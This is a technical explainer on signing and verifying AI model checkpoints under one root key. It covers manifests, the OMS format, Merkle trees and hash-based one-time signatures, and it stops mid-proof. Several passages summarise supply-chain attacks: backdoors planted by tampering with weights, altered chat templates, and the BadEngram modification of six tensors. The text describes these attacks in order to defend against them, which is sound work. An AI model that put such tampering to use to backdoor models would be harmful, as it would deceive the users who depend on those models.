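# Authenticating many signed AI model checkpoints under one root verification key

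## What it takes to check many checkpoints with one key

Checkpoint authentication uses cryptography to show that a copy of an AI model is the one its developer issued. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a developer saves them to files many times during and after training. Some of these files stay in the developer's own storage, while others are released to the public, often through a model hub (a website that stores models for download), and then copied to company mirrors, cloud storage buckets and the computing clusters that run the model. Someone who receives a set of very large files under a familiar name needs to know whether the bytes are the developer's. Ideally, that person obtains a single public key once and can use it to check everything the developer has saved or ever will save.

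An attacker can interfere at many points along the route. When Google announced a software library for signing models in April 2025, it described three stages that usually fall to different teams or even different companies. One trains a large model, another adapts it to a task, and a third builds it into an application. Hubs carry the weights from each stage to the next. Someone who tampers with the files on the way can shift the model's behaviour a little, plant a backdoor that only certain inputs trigger, or exploit the file format so that loading the model runs hostile code. Attackers also target the hubs. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder got into part of the hub's production systems in July 2026, though the company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

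If the developer signs a model and the user checks the signature, the user doesn't have to trust the distributor not to alter it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry AI security coalition CoSAI, describes the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model as "completely eliminated". That is true for users who check the signature against the right key. The harder part is getting them the right key for large numbers of models over many years.

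### Why there are so many checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, with the files needed to use it or to resume training from it. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) lists what a checkpoint contains. The weights take four bytes per parameter, where a parameter is a single weight. Two more arrays of the same size hold running averages that the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, needs to continue. The rest is tiny and consists of step counters, the position in the training data, and the state of the random-number generators. The total is about 12 bytes per parameter, or 1,863 GiB (2 TB) for a model with 166.7 billion parameters. A release is a checkpoint that the developer hands to others as a finished model, and it can leave out the optimiser's arrays.

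Training takes weeks and machines fail, so developers save checkpoints often. They also use these checkpoints to study a run afterwards. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, publishes its intermediate checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports 1,707 of them for a suite of five small models, mostly saved every 1,000 training steps. Researchers use them to find out when a capability emerges, or to start several experiments from the same point.

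More copies follow once the main training ends. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* lists two base models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, from which three lines of further training branch off. Each line has one model after training on example answers, another after training on preferences between answers, and a third after reinforcement learning, so the family has eleven members, not counting intermediate saves. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open multimodal models, describes a similar layout, with one repository for each stage after the main training and the major intermediate checkpoints as branches of the final models' repositories. Others may then fine-tune a model by training it further on narrower data, or quantise it by rounding its weights to fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Rounding changes nearly every byte, so a signature on the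 original does not verify the quantised copy. CoSAI therefore asks producers for a new signature on every derived model.

Suppose a developer produces 1,000 releases and 1,000,000 training checkpoints in ten years, each of 1 TB. That size is realistic. At 12 bytes per parameter, 1 TB holds the full training state of a model with about 83 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it holds a release of a trillion parameters, slightly more than the 975 billion that Brodsky's *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI* reports for the open-weight model Inkling. A million training checkpoints is a generous assumption, since it would take nearly 600 suites like Olmicro, but a large laboratory that keeps the checkpoints from its experiments could reach it. A million in ten years is 274 a day, or about one every five minutes. The releases total a petabyte and the training checkpoints an exabyte.

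### Digests and signatures

Public-key cryptography can run over a short digest of a checkpoint instead of the full terabyte. A cryptographic hash function H takes data of any length and returns a digest, a short string of fixed length that stands for the data. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the input is a single word or a whole checkpoint. The same input always gives the same digest, and flipping one bit of the input gives a digest that looks unrelated to the first.

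The digest can stand for the data because three kinds of search are infeasible. Preimage resistance means that nobody who has only a digest y can feasibly find an input x with H(x) = y. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody who has x can feasibly find a different x′ with H(x′) = H(x). The general attack on either is to try inputs until one fits, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts for a 256-bit digest. Collision resistance is a stronger requirement, that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same digest. Because the attacker can choose both inputs, q trial inputs give about q²/2 pairs, each of which matches with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so a match becomes likely near q = 2¹²⁸, which is still infeasible.

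An outsider who wants to swap the files of a published checkpoint needs a second preimage, but an insider, or a supplier whose files go into the checkpoint before the developer signs it, needs only a collision. The attacker makes a harmless file and a harmful one with the same digest, waits for the developer to sign the harmless one, then ships the harmful one. Accidental matches are not a concern, because a million checkpoints form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and the chance that any pair shares a 256-bit digest is around 4 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

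A digest alone does not say whose data it stands for. A user who copies it from the page that offers the files learns only that the page is consistent with itself. Digital signatures supply the missing link. A signature scheme has three procedures:

- Key generation produces a signing key, which the developer keeps secret, and a matching verification key, which anyone may have.
- Signing takes the signing key and a message and returns a signature.
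- Verification takes the verification key, the message and the signature, and returns "accept" or "reject".

Verification requires no secret, so anyone can check a signature without being able to create one. A forgery is a signature that passes verification on a message the key holder never signed. Cryptographers use a strict standard under which an attacker who sees genuine signatures on messages of their choice must still be unable to forge a signature on any other message. This standard suits a developer who publishes thousands of signatures on models trained partly on outsiders' data, because outsiders can see the signatures and may influence what gets signed.

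In practice, the developer makes a manifest listing the checkpoint's files with the digest of each, then signs a short digest of the manifest. The signature is only as secure as the hash function, because a signature for one file is also valid for any other file with the same digest. A valid signature shows only that somebody with the signing key signed this digest. CoSAI notes that it doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, although a developer can sign statements about those as well.

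### One key pair per checkpoint

A developer could make a fresh key pair for each checkpoint, sign once and destroy the signing key. This isn't necessary, since an ordinary signing key can sign many messages, but it means that a thief who breaks into the signing machine finds no key that could sign a false version of an earlier checkpoint.

Anyone can make a key pair, including an impostor, so a user who wants to check checkpoint 614,203 must know that verification key 614,203 really is the developer's. To check the whole history, the user needs an authentic list of a million keys. At 32 bytes a key, the list takes only 32 MB to store, but it is hard to keep current because a new key is added every five minutes for ten years, and each one has to reach the user over a channel that attackers cannot alter. If such a channel existed, the developer could use it to send each checkpoint's 32-byte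 digest and would not need signatures.

The user therefore needs a root key, which is a single public verification key they already hold and trust, and a way to use it to check each of the million items.

### The hash tree

The cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised a way to shrink such a list in the late 1970s. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, is a binary tree in which each node is the hash of its two children, so that the top value commits to every leaf. With eight checkpoints, let h0 to h7 be the hashes of their digests:

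```
                         T = H(P, Q)
                 /                        \
          P = H(A, B)                  Q = H(C, D)
          /         \                  /         \
   A=H(h0,h1)   B=H(h2,h3)      C=H(h4,h5)   D=H(h6,h7)
     /   \        /   \           /   \        /   \
    h0   h1      h2   h3         h4   h5      h6   h7
```

A user who already trusts T and wants to check a download of checkpoint 5 needs three more values, h4, D and P. These are the siblings of the nodes on the way from h5 to the top, and together they form the inclusion path. The user hashes the download to get h5, computes C = H(h4, h5), Q = H(C, D) and H(P, Q), and compares the last result with T. The checkpoint's position determines the order of the inputs to each hash. Five is 101 in binary, and reading from the last digit, a 1 puts the sibling on the left and a 0 puts it on the right, so h4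 goes on the left, D on the right and P on the left.

The path can come from anybody, including an attacker. Suppose an attacker made a path that also led from a false checkpoint at position 5 to T. The true and false computations would start from different data and end in the same value, so at some step two different inputs would give the same output. That would be a collision in H, which is infeasible to find. Implementations must also put one byte in front of the input when they hash a leaf and a different byte when they hash an inner node. Otherwise, an attacker could present the inner nodes C and D as a leaf's data.

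A path has one hash for each level of the tree, and the number of levels grows with the logarithm of the number of leaves. Eight leaves need 3 hashes, the 1,000 releases need 10, and a million checkpoints need 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, a 20-hash path takes 640 bytes, compared with 32 MB for a list of all million hashes. Building the tree also takes little compute, about two million hashes of very short inputs.

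T depends on every leaf, so adding a ninth checkpoint or changing any of the eight gives a new T. A user who stored T in the first year cannot use it to check anything from the second. The developer can solve this by filling the leaves in advance with things that exist before the checkpoints do, such as public keys, or by signing each new top value with a long-lived key. Practical designs combine the two methods.

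### Four things to secure

Any such design has to secure integrity, origin, the order and completeness of the history, and survival of key loss.

Integrity means that the bytes are exactly the ones the developer signed. The guarantee covers only the time between signing and checking. If a dishonest employee alters a model after training but before signing, the signature will be valid for the altered model. CoSAI therefore advises producers to sign as early as possible, and consumers to verify again immediately before loading the model into memory. Google's claim that signing protects every user depends on the assumption that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

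Origin means that the signer was this developer. In May 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), an imitation of an OpenAI release reached the top of the hub's trending list with about 244,000 downloads, a number its makers may have inflated. They had copied the description almost word for word and added a script that installed software for stealing passwords and other data. The fake files could have arrived intact and would have passed a check against a digest on the same page. Account names are also weak evidence of origin. Models on the hub are named Author/ModelName, and somebody else can register an author's name after the author deletes the account. Researchers at Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this problem, as SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* reported.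 A root key that the user already holds does not depend on who owns the account.

Order and completeness are easy to overlook, because every signature can be valid even when checkpoints are out of order or missing. A mirror might keep serving last year's release after the developer has replaced it to fix a dangerous flaw. Someone might pass off a checkpoint from before safety training as the finished model. Users of Olmo 3 fetch an intermediate checkpoint by a branch name such as `stage1-step10000`, and whoever controls the repository can point that name at different files. A researcher studying when a skill appeared would be misled if two checkpoints were swapped or one were missing. The developer could also sign two different models as the same version, then give one to the public and the other to an inspector. Google's remedy is a public log of signatures, which it says guarantees that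 every user gets the same model. That works only if someone compares the log's entries with what users receive.

A developer may lose a signing key and be unable to sign anything more, or a thief may copy the key and sign anything with it. CoSAI warns that long-lived keys can leak and cites the SolarWinds breach, but the attackers there didn't need to steal a key. They planted their code in the company's build system, and the company's normal process signed it. Google recommends tools that tie each signature to a login identity, so the developer has no long-lived secret to guard, but users must trust the services that check the logins.

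The worst damage from the theft of a signing key is to checkpoints signed before the theft. A thief can write any date into what he signs, so the signature alone cannot show whether a checkpoint is genuine and from the third year or a forgery made in the eighth. Unless an independent record shows what the developer had signed before the theft, every checkpoint under that key is in doubt. A good design limits the doubt to a small part of the million checkpoints and lets the developer continue signing while users keep the same root key. The root key itself is hard to replace because copies of it are in software on machines the developer does not control, and there is no higher key to sign a replacement.

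## Reducing a checkpoint to one digest that can be signed

Whatever structure connects the root key to a checkpoint, the key at the bottom signs a digest of a few dozen bytes. The developer has to turn a directory of files totalling 1 TB into that digest, and a stranger with the same files has to be able to get the same result ten years later. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the checkpoint's files by their paths inside its directory.
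2. Hash each file.
3. Write the paths and digests into a manifest, in a fixed order and layout.
4. Hash the manifest and sign the result.

The verifier checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk and compares each digest with its entry.

The order of the entries must be fixed because reordering them changes the bytes and therefore the digest. Two computers may list the same directory in different orders, so the developer has to sort the entries. *Modelstamp* (2026) describes a tool that checks model files before loading them. The tool writes its manifest as JSON, a common text format for structured data, with sorted keys and no optional spaces. It then authenticates the manifest with a secret that the writer and the checker share. That can work inside one team, but anyone who can check such a manifest can also forge one, so a public release needs a public-key signature.

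A developer could also skip the manifest and either sign every file separately or run one hash over everything. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains the drawbacks. With a signature per file, someone can combine files from two releases and every signature will still pass. With one hash over the whole model, a new configuration file means rehashing the full terabyte, and a user who needs only part of the model has to download all of it. A program can hash a file piece by piece, as Modelstamp does 1 MiB at a time, so Red Hat is wrong that checking a single signature requires loading the entire model into memory.

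### The OMS format, layer by layer

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a format for signed manifests called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a format for models of any type and size. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has shipped an OMS signature with every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Hugging Face has an older method, in which publishers sign each upload with a personal key, but *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 2% of the hub's models use it.

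An OMS signature is a separate file, `model.sig` by default, which sits next to the model. Because it is outside the weight files, it works the same way for every weight format. It has four layers:

```
Sigstore bundle
 ├─ verification material (key, certificate, log entry)
 └─ DSSE envelope
     ├─ signature
     └─ in-toto statement
         └─ file paths and their digests
```

The innermost layer is the list of paths and digests. The reference software comes from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, and can hash with SHA-256, BLAKE2, or BLAKE3.

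The list sits inside a statement defined by in-toto, a framework for signed records about software. The *Statement layer specification* gives a statement four fields: the format version, a subject (the artifacts, each with a name and a digest), a predicate type, and a predicate. The predicate holds whatever the signer asserts about the subject, and software uses the predicate type to determine how to read it.

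Sources describe the OMS subject differently. Sigstore's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), describes it as the list of file paths and digests. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by project contributor ralphbean, describes it as a single root hash for the whole model, which lets other documents refer to the model by one value. Both layouts can cover the same files, but their bytes differ, so a verifier in the tenth year must support whichever layout the developer used in the first. Compatibility has already been a problem. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0.1 restored support for signatures from before version 1.0 because production systems had them, and it had to reproduce the old version's bugs to do so.

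The statement and its signature go into a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE). The signature covers the statement's exact bytes and a label for their type. The verifier checks the received bytes before reading the list, so it doesn't have to regenerate the JSON character for character. A fixed order still matters for the root hash and for any other record that refers to the manifest by its digest.

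The outermost layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds what the verifier needs to check the signature. This may be a public key or its identifier, a chain of certificates, or a short-lived certificate with an entry from a transparency log. OpenSSF keeps the hashing scheme and the format the same in every case, so a developer can change how it links keys to the root key without changing how it hashes checkpoints. The verifier still has to connect any key in the bundle to the root key.

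### What the manifest has to cover

A manifest protects only the files it lists, and weights are not the only files that affect a model's behaviour. The tokenizer splits text into the units the model reads, the configuration sets the model's structure, and the chat template formats a conversation as text for the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on these other files. If the developer signs only the weights or the packaged program, an attacker can later change a template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature when the model runs stops the attack.

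Leaving some of the weights out of the digest is just as dangerous. *BadEngram* (2026) studies models that keep part of their knowledge in a separate memory table. The attack leaves the table unchanged and modifies six tensors (arrays of weights) that feed the table's contents into the rest of the model, so checking only the table does not detect it. The paper's verifier compares the checkpoint with a signed manifest of every file and rejects anything missing, extra or modified. It accepted an untouched production checkpoint and, after the attack, flagged exactly the six changed tensors.

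Extra files matter because a program may load whatever it finds in the directory. PyTorch's older weight format, pickle, can run code when a program opens it, so an attacker could take over the machine by adding a pickle file next to safe weights. The `--ignore_unsigned_files` option in Sigstore's software accepts files that the manifest does not list. This is useful when a download tool leaves its own files behind, but it removes the protection against files an attacker adds.

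The digest has to leave out the signature file, which cannot contain its own digest, and the software also skips Git's records by default. Since version 1.1.0, Sigstore signatures have included a list of the files the signer ignored, and the verifier ignores the same ones. The developer should keep that list short, because anyone can change an ignored file without causing the check to fail.

A training checkpoint's manifest must also cover the files needed to resume training, because resuming from altered optimiser state produces a different model. The optimiser's arrays take 8 of the 12 bytes per parameter. If these arrays are in separate files with their own manifest entries, a researcher who wants only the weights of a 1 TB checkpoint can hash about 333 GB and tell the verifier to ignore the rest.

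### Files, shards or tensors

SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks. Each step mixes the next block into the 32-byte state from the previous step, so the steps must run in order. A 1 TB file takes 15.6 billion steps, and extra processors cannot speed them up.

One solution is to cut large files into shards, hash each shard separately and list its digest in the manifest with its position. Sigstore's software can hash whole files or shards, with a default shard size of 1 GB. At that size, a 1 TB checkpoint has 1,000 entries, or 32 KB of digests. Names and punctuation bring each entry to about 316 bytes in *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a system that checks models on graphics processors (GPUs). Manifests for a million such checkpoints would then take about 0.3 TB, which is negligible compared with the exabyte of weights.

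Sentry goes further and builds a hash tree inside the model. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes them in parallel and combines the hashes in pairs until one digest remains. A 1 TB checkpoint would have 122 million blocks. This digest differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same bytes, so the signed record has to include the method as well as the value. The *Sentry slides* show a record with the label MERKLE-GPU-SHA256 beside the digest. The block size also has to be fixed.

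Sentry can also use lattice hashing, which adds the block digests together instead of hashing them in pairs. It treats each 64-byte digest as 32 numbers of 16 bits and adds them position by position, dropping any carry:

L = h(1, M₁) + h(2, M₂) + … + h(k, Mₖ), with each number taken modulo 2¹⁶

Here Mᵢ is block i, and including its number i prevents an attacker from reordering blocks. When one block changes, the signer subtracts its old digest and adds the new one, without rehashing the rest of the model. However, a sum is much easier to attack than a hash tree. An attacker can prepare many variants of many blocks and look for a combination that leaves the sum unchanged. With a 64-byte sum and about a million blocks to vary (8.6 GB of a 1 TB checkpoint), a generalised birthday search takes roughly 2⁴⁵ hash computations, which is feasible. Finding a second preimage of SHA-256 takes about 2²⁵⁶.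 A developer who wants signatures to last for years should use a hash tree or a much longer sum.

The unit can also be a tensor. Sentry can list a digest for each layer, which reveals the layers that fine-tuning changed. This is somewhat slower, especially for models with many small layers. The Sigstore documentation mentions tensors as a possible unit, but the software does not support them yet.

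### How long hashing takes

Gan and Ghodsi compared hashing on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory, to hashing on a 64-core AMD Threadripper PRO 5995WX processor with Python's standard library. Their models ranged from 270 MB to 8,623 MB, and the largest was GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters. The processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, depending on the hash function, while saving the model to disk took 34 seconds.

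The fastest tree method on the GPU was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The largest speedup was for SHA3, a hash function that the CPU runs slowly. For SHA-256, which modern CPUs run faster using special instructions, the largest speedup on the same GPU was about 30 times. An A100, a data-centre GPU, achieved a speedup of 52 times on GPT2-XL. Signing took about 9 milliseconds for a record with one digest and at most 38 milliseconds for a record with a digest for every layer, so hashing takes nearly all the time.

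Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, describe a similar system for Intel GPUs. They estimate that a CPU would take several minutes for 100 GB, tens of minutes for 1 TB, and 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which is 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second in the last case. For the GPU they cite under a millisecond per gigabyte, or more than 1 TB per second. That could only apply to data already in the GPU's memory, because the link they describe from main memory to the GPU carries 32 GB per second and would take at least 31 seconds to move 1 TB.

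Gan and Ghodsi's slowest processor run, 8,623 MB in 26 seconds, gives a cautious rate of 0.33 GB per second. If every stream runs at that rate and storage can keep up, a 1 TB checkpoint takes:

| How the developer splits the work | Streams | Time | Read speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file | 1 | 50 minutes | 0.33 GB/s |
| Twenty files of 50 GB | 20 | 2.5 minutes | 6.6 GB/s |
| 1,000 shards of 1 GB, one 64-core machine | 64 | 48 seconds | 21 GB/s |
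| 1,000 shards of 1 GB, many machines | 1,000 | 3 seconds | 330 GB/s |

The second row uses 50 GB because Red Hat gives that as Hugging Face's single-file limit. At the rates that Spoczynski and Melara's estimate implies, a single stream would take 6 to 12 minutes.

Even at the slow rate, hashing a million checkpoints over ten years takes fewer than ten streams running continuously, and storage has to deliver an average of 3.2 GB per second. Large training runs usually save checkpoints from many machines at once, and each machine can hash its own part as it writes. Speed is more of a problem for users, who may want to check a model every time they load it.

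### The same model with a different digest

A file digest covers the arrangement of the data as well as the weights. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file in safetensors, a common format for released models, as a JSON header that lists each tensor's name, shape, number type and position in the file, followed by the raw numbers. Repacking 200 of these files into 50 larger ones moves tensors between files and changes the headers, so the old manifest no longer matches even though the weights are bit-for-bit identical. Converting a model from pickle to safetensors has the same effect.

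Metadata can cause the same problem. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. One common tool writes the location of a helper file on the user's disk into the GGUF header, so two people who run the same conversion can get files with identical tensors but different digests.

A digest computed from the tensors stays the same through repacking and any conversion that leaves the tensors and their names unchanged. To compute it, the developer hashes each tensor's name, number type, shape and raw bytes, then sorts the results by name and hashes the list. The shape is included because the same bytes can be a 2 × 3 table or a 3 × 2 one. The digest does not cover the tokenizer, the configuration or the chat template, which in GGUF sit in the same file as the weights. A manifest can include file digests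 for ordinary checks and the tensor digest to show that two differently packed copies hold the same weights. Without a tensor digest, the developer has to sign every repacked version.

### Derived models and their parents

A quantised or fine-tuned copy is a new model and needs its own signature. Users cannot tell from the original's signature which of many quantised copies to accept. The person who quantised a copy can sign it, but that proves only who made the file, and an attacker could sign a backdoored copy just as easily.

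Liu and Tsai looked at whether outsiders could check the link by repeating the quantisation. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 were in scope, and none of those recorded everything needed to rebuild its file exactly. All 198 omitted the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings. Some compilers fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice, which can change the quantised weights.

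The missing information could often be recovered. The two researchers tried to rebuild two files from each of four repositories whose descriptions named the software version. The descriptions alone were enough for one of the eight files. After the researchers added the compiler setting and the list of each tensor's precision, seven of the eight came out identical on an ordinary x86 processor. They also tried to recompute one model's calibration file, a set of statistics that guides the rounding. Their version differed slightly from the published one, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Rebuilding a quantised model exactly therefore requires the original calibration file.

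The proposed manifest for a quantised model lists the parent model's digest, the recipe, the calibration file's digest, the software and its build settings, and other components such as the chat template. Anyone can repeat the quantisation and compare the result. This check cannot detect a backdoor in the parent that becomes active only after quantisation, because a correct rebuild reproduces the backdoor too.

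A developer can record a parent checkpoint's digest in an added field of the in-toto statement's predicate, or in a separate signed statement. ralphbean's *OMS model signature and other attestations* lists two kinds of statement that can accompany the OMS signature: a record of how the developer built the model, and an inventory of its parts, including the models it came from. Sharif's individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, covers signatures on both full-precision and quantised weights. According to Liu and Tsai, it records the digests of the source weights, the quantised file and the quantising tool, but none of the specifications they examined requires the calibration file as an input.

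The entry should hold the digest of the parent's manifest instead of a repository or branch name, since a name can later point to a different model. If every manifest does this, the digest of the final model also fixes the digests of all its ancestors. The same method works along a training run. If the checkpoint from step 10,000 lists the digest of the one from step 9,000, and so on through the series, a user can detect a missing or misplaced checkpoint. However, the entry shows only which parent the signer named. The only way to confirm that the child came from that parent is to rebuild it, which is rarely practical for fine-tuning because it is expensive and seldom repeats bit for bit on GPUs.

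Some fine-tuning produces a small adapter file that works only with a particular base model. If the adapter's manifest does not include the base model's digest, an attacker can pair a genuine adapter with a different signed base model, and both signatures will pass.

### How mistakes show up

Most errors in this procedure make a genuine checkpoint fail verification. If the software does not sort the files, the root hash may match on one computer but not on another, even though every file is correct. If a hub or version-control tool rewrites a file during upload, for example by changing the line endings in `config.json`, that file's entry fails while the weights pass. The developer can catch both problems by downloading the published copy to another computer and verifying it before announcing the release.

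Error messages can be misleading. In Red Hat's example, the user signs a model, deletes `config.json` and runs the check again. The software reports a signature mismatch, although the signature is still valid and the fault is a missing file. Since version 1.1.0, Sigstore's software has given the reason for a mismatch.

Other errors let a bad checkpoint pass. Someone may verify the files on a shared disk but then load an older copy from a local cache. An attacker may also change the data after the check and before the model runs. Spoczynski and Melara describe this gap between checking and running for systems that hash the weights on the CPU and then move them to a GPU. The developer can also sign a digest that doesn't match the saved files, if it hashes the weights in memory and the disk write fails halfway. To catch this, it should read the saved files back and compare digests before it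 deletes anything.

A checkpoint's label can also be wrong. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) studied how abilities develop during training, using public checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open language models. Its software hashed every checkpoint and checked that all the digests in a series differed. The check failed for one widely copied version of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, in which checkpoints with different step labels held identical weights. File sizes were normal and every file loaded without an error. Signing the checkpoints would not have revealed the error, because a developer can sign a mislabelled file. The developer in the running example should put the training step in each manifest and refuse to sign a checkpoint whose tensor digest already appears under another step.

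## Putting many one-time keys under one hash tree

The developer now has a 32-byte digest for each checkpoint and needs a key to sign it. Keys can be generated before the checkpoints they will sign exist, so the developer generates all the one-time keys in advance, hashes their public keys into a tree and publishes the top of the tree as the root key. *Spinel* (2026), a paper that builds such trees with a new kind of hash function, calls this the Merkle signature scheme.

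The one-time keys also need only a hash function. This matters for a root key that has to last ten years or more. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes*, Cooper, Apon and colleagues (2020) expect a large quantum computer to break every scheme in the main US signature standard of the time, but not good hash functions.

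### Lamport's one-time signature

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed the simplest such scheme in the 1970s. For a 256-bit digest it works as follows:

1. For each bit of the digest, the signer picks two random 32-byte secrets, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. The 512 secrets are the signing key.
2. The signer hashes each secret. The 512 hashes are the public key, which takes 16,384 bytes.
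3. To sign a digest, the signer reveals one secret for each bit, the one that matches the bit's value. The signature is 256 secrets, or 8,192 bytes.
4. The verifier hashes each revealed secret and compares the result with the public key's entry for that bit and value.

Suppose the digest had only three bits, 101. The signer would reveal the secrets for "bit one is 1", "bit two is 0" and "bit three is 1". An attacker who wants a signature on 100 needs the secret for "bit three is 0" but has only its hash, so the attacker would have to find a preimage. A second signature from the same key would reveal more of the secrets, so each key may sign only once.

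*Using Hash-Based Signatures to Bootstrap Quantum Key Distribution* (2011) puts Lamport's keys directly under a hash tree. A tree of height H, meaning H levels of hashing above the leaves, allows 2^H signatures under one short public key. Each signature must also include the 256 hashes whose secrets stay hidden, so that the verifier can rebuild the one-time public key. With a 20-hash inclusion path, a signature is 17,024 bytes. This is negligible next to a 1 TB checkpoint, but a million such signatures take 17 GB. A scheme from the same period produces signatures about one-fifteenth the size.

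### Winternitz chains and their checksum

Robert Winternitz's improvement signs several bits with one secret. The signer repeatedly hashes a random secret x to get a chain of values x, H(x), H(H(x)) and so on. With 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15, one chain can sign one hexadecimal digit, or four bits. The value at position 15 is public. To sign the digit 6, the signer reveals the value at position 6. The verifier hashes it nine more times and checks that the result matches the public value. Anyone can compute later values in the chain by hashing, but computing earlier ones requires finding a preimage.

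Revealing one value per digit isn't safe by itself. An attacker who sees the value at position 6 can hash it once and obtain a valid signature on the digit 7. The signer therefore also signs a checksum, which is the sum of the distances from each digit to 15. Cooper and colleagues give an example with a shortened 32-bit digest, 63F1E90B in hexadecimal. Its digits are 6, 3, 15, 1, 14, 9, 0 and 11, so the checksum is

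9 + 12 + 0 + 14 + 1 + 6 + 15 + 4 = 61,

which is 3D in hexadecimal. Two more chains sign the digits 3 and D:

| Chain | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 6 | 3 | F | 1 | E | 9 | 0 | B | 3 | D |
| Hashes by the signer | 6 | 3 | 15 | 1 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 11 | 3 | 13 |
| Hashes by the verifier | 9 | 12 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 4 | 12 | 2 |

If an attacker raises the first digit from 6 to 7, which takes one extra hash on chain 0, the checksum falls from 61 to 60, or 3C in hexadecimal. The forged signature then needs the value at position 12 of chain 9, but the original signature contains only the value at position 13, and getting from 13 back to 12 requires a preimage.

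The same happens with any other digest. If one of its digits is lower than the corresponding signed digit, the attacker cannot compute the value needed for that chain. If none is lower, at least one is higher, so the checksum is smaller. The smaller checksum has a lower digit at the leftmost place where the two checksums differ, and the attacker cannot compute the value needed for that checksum chain.

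Longer chains sign more bits each, so the signature contains fewer values, but the number of hashes grows much faster than the signature shrinks. McGrew, Curcio and Fluhrer (2019), in *Leighton-Micali Hash-Based Signatures*, list four settings for a 256-bit hash. Their parameter w is the number of bits that each chain signs, and a one-time key takes p(2^w − 1) + 1 hashes to generate, where p is the number of chains:

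| w | Positions per chain | Chains (p) | One-time signature | Hashes to generate one key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 265 | 8,516 bytes | 266 |
| 2 | 4 | 133 | 4,292 bytes | 400 |
| 4 | 16 | 67 | 2,180 bytes | 1,006 |
| 8 | 256 | 34 | 1,124 bytes | 8,671 |

Going from w = 4 to w = 8 halves the signature size and multiplies the work by more than eight. Signing and verifying each take about half as many hashes as generating the key, because the signer computes part of each hash chain and the verifier computes the rest.

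### From many keys to one

Merkle's step is to put these keys under a tree. For each one-time key, the signer hashes the public ends of all its chains together into one value, K. The hash of K is a leaf. With eight keys the tree looks like this, where square brackets mark the values in the inclusion path of leaf 2, and stars mark the values that a verifier computes:

```
                         T*  (root key)
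                 /                        \
              P*                           [Q]
          /         \                  /         \
       [A]           B*               C           D
     /     \       /     \         /     \     /     \
    h0     h1    h2*    [h3]      h4     h5   h6     h7
    |      |      |      |        |      |    |      |
    K0     K1     K2*    K3       K4     K5   K6     K7
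```

The developer generates all eight keys, builds the tree and gives users T. The signing key consists of the eight one-time signing keys and the number of the next unused leaf. To sign a checkpoint's manifest, the signer takes the next leaf, records it as used, signs the digest with that leaf's chains, and attaches the leaf number and the inclusion path. The tree never changes, so users can verify all eight signatures with the same root key, T.

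### Checking one signature in full

Suppose that leaf 2 signed a manifest with the shortened digest 63F1E90B. The signature consists of the leaf number 2, ten chain values and the path h3, A, Q. A user who holds T checks it in this order:

1. Hash the manifest to get 63F1E90B, and compute the checksum 3D.
2. Hash the ten chain values 9, 12, 0, 14, 1, 6, 15, 4, 12 and 2 more times respectively. This gives the ten chain ends.
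3. Hash the ten ends together to get K2.
4. Compute h2 = H(K2).
5. Compute B = H(h2, h3). The leaf number 2 is 010 in binary, so the siblings go on the right, the left and the right in turn.
6. Compute P = H(A, B).
7. Compute H(P, Q), and accept only if the result equals T.

The user then hashes the checkpoint's files and compares them with the manifest, as for any other signature scheme.

A Winternitz signature can leave out the one-time public key, here K2, because the verifier derives it from the chain values. As a result, a changed manifest, a damaged path, a wrong leaf number and a wrong root key all lead to a final value that differs from T, and the verifier can't tell from the calculation which of them caused the mismatch.

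### Why a forger has to break the hash function

Suppose a forger produces a signature that passes under T, on a manifest that the developer never signed, and that the signature names leaf 2. The developer's original calculation and the verifier's calculation both end in T. Comparing them from the top down leads to one of four cases:

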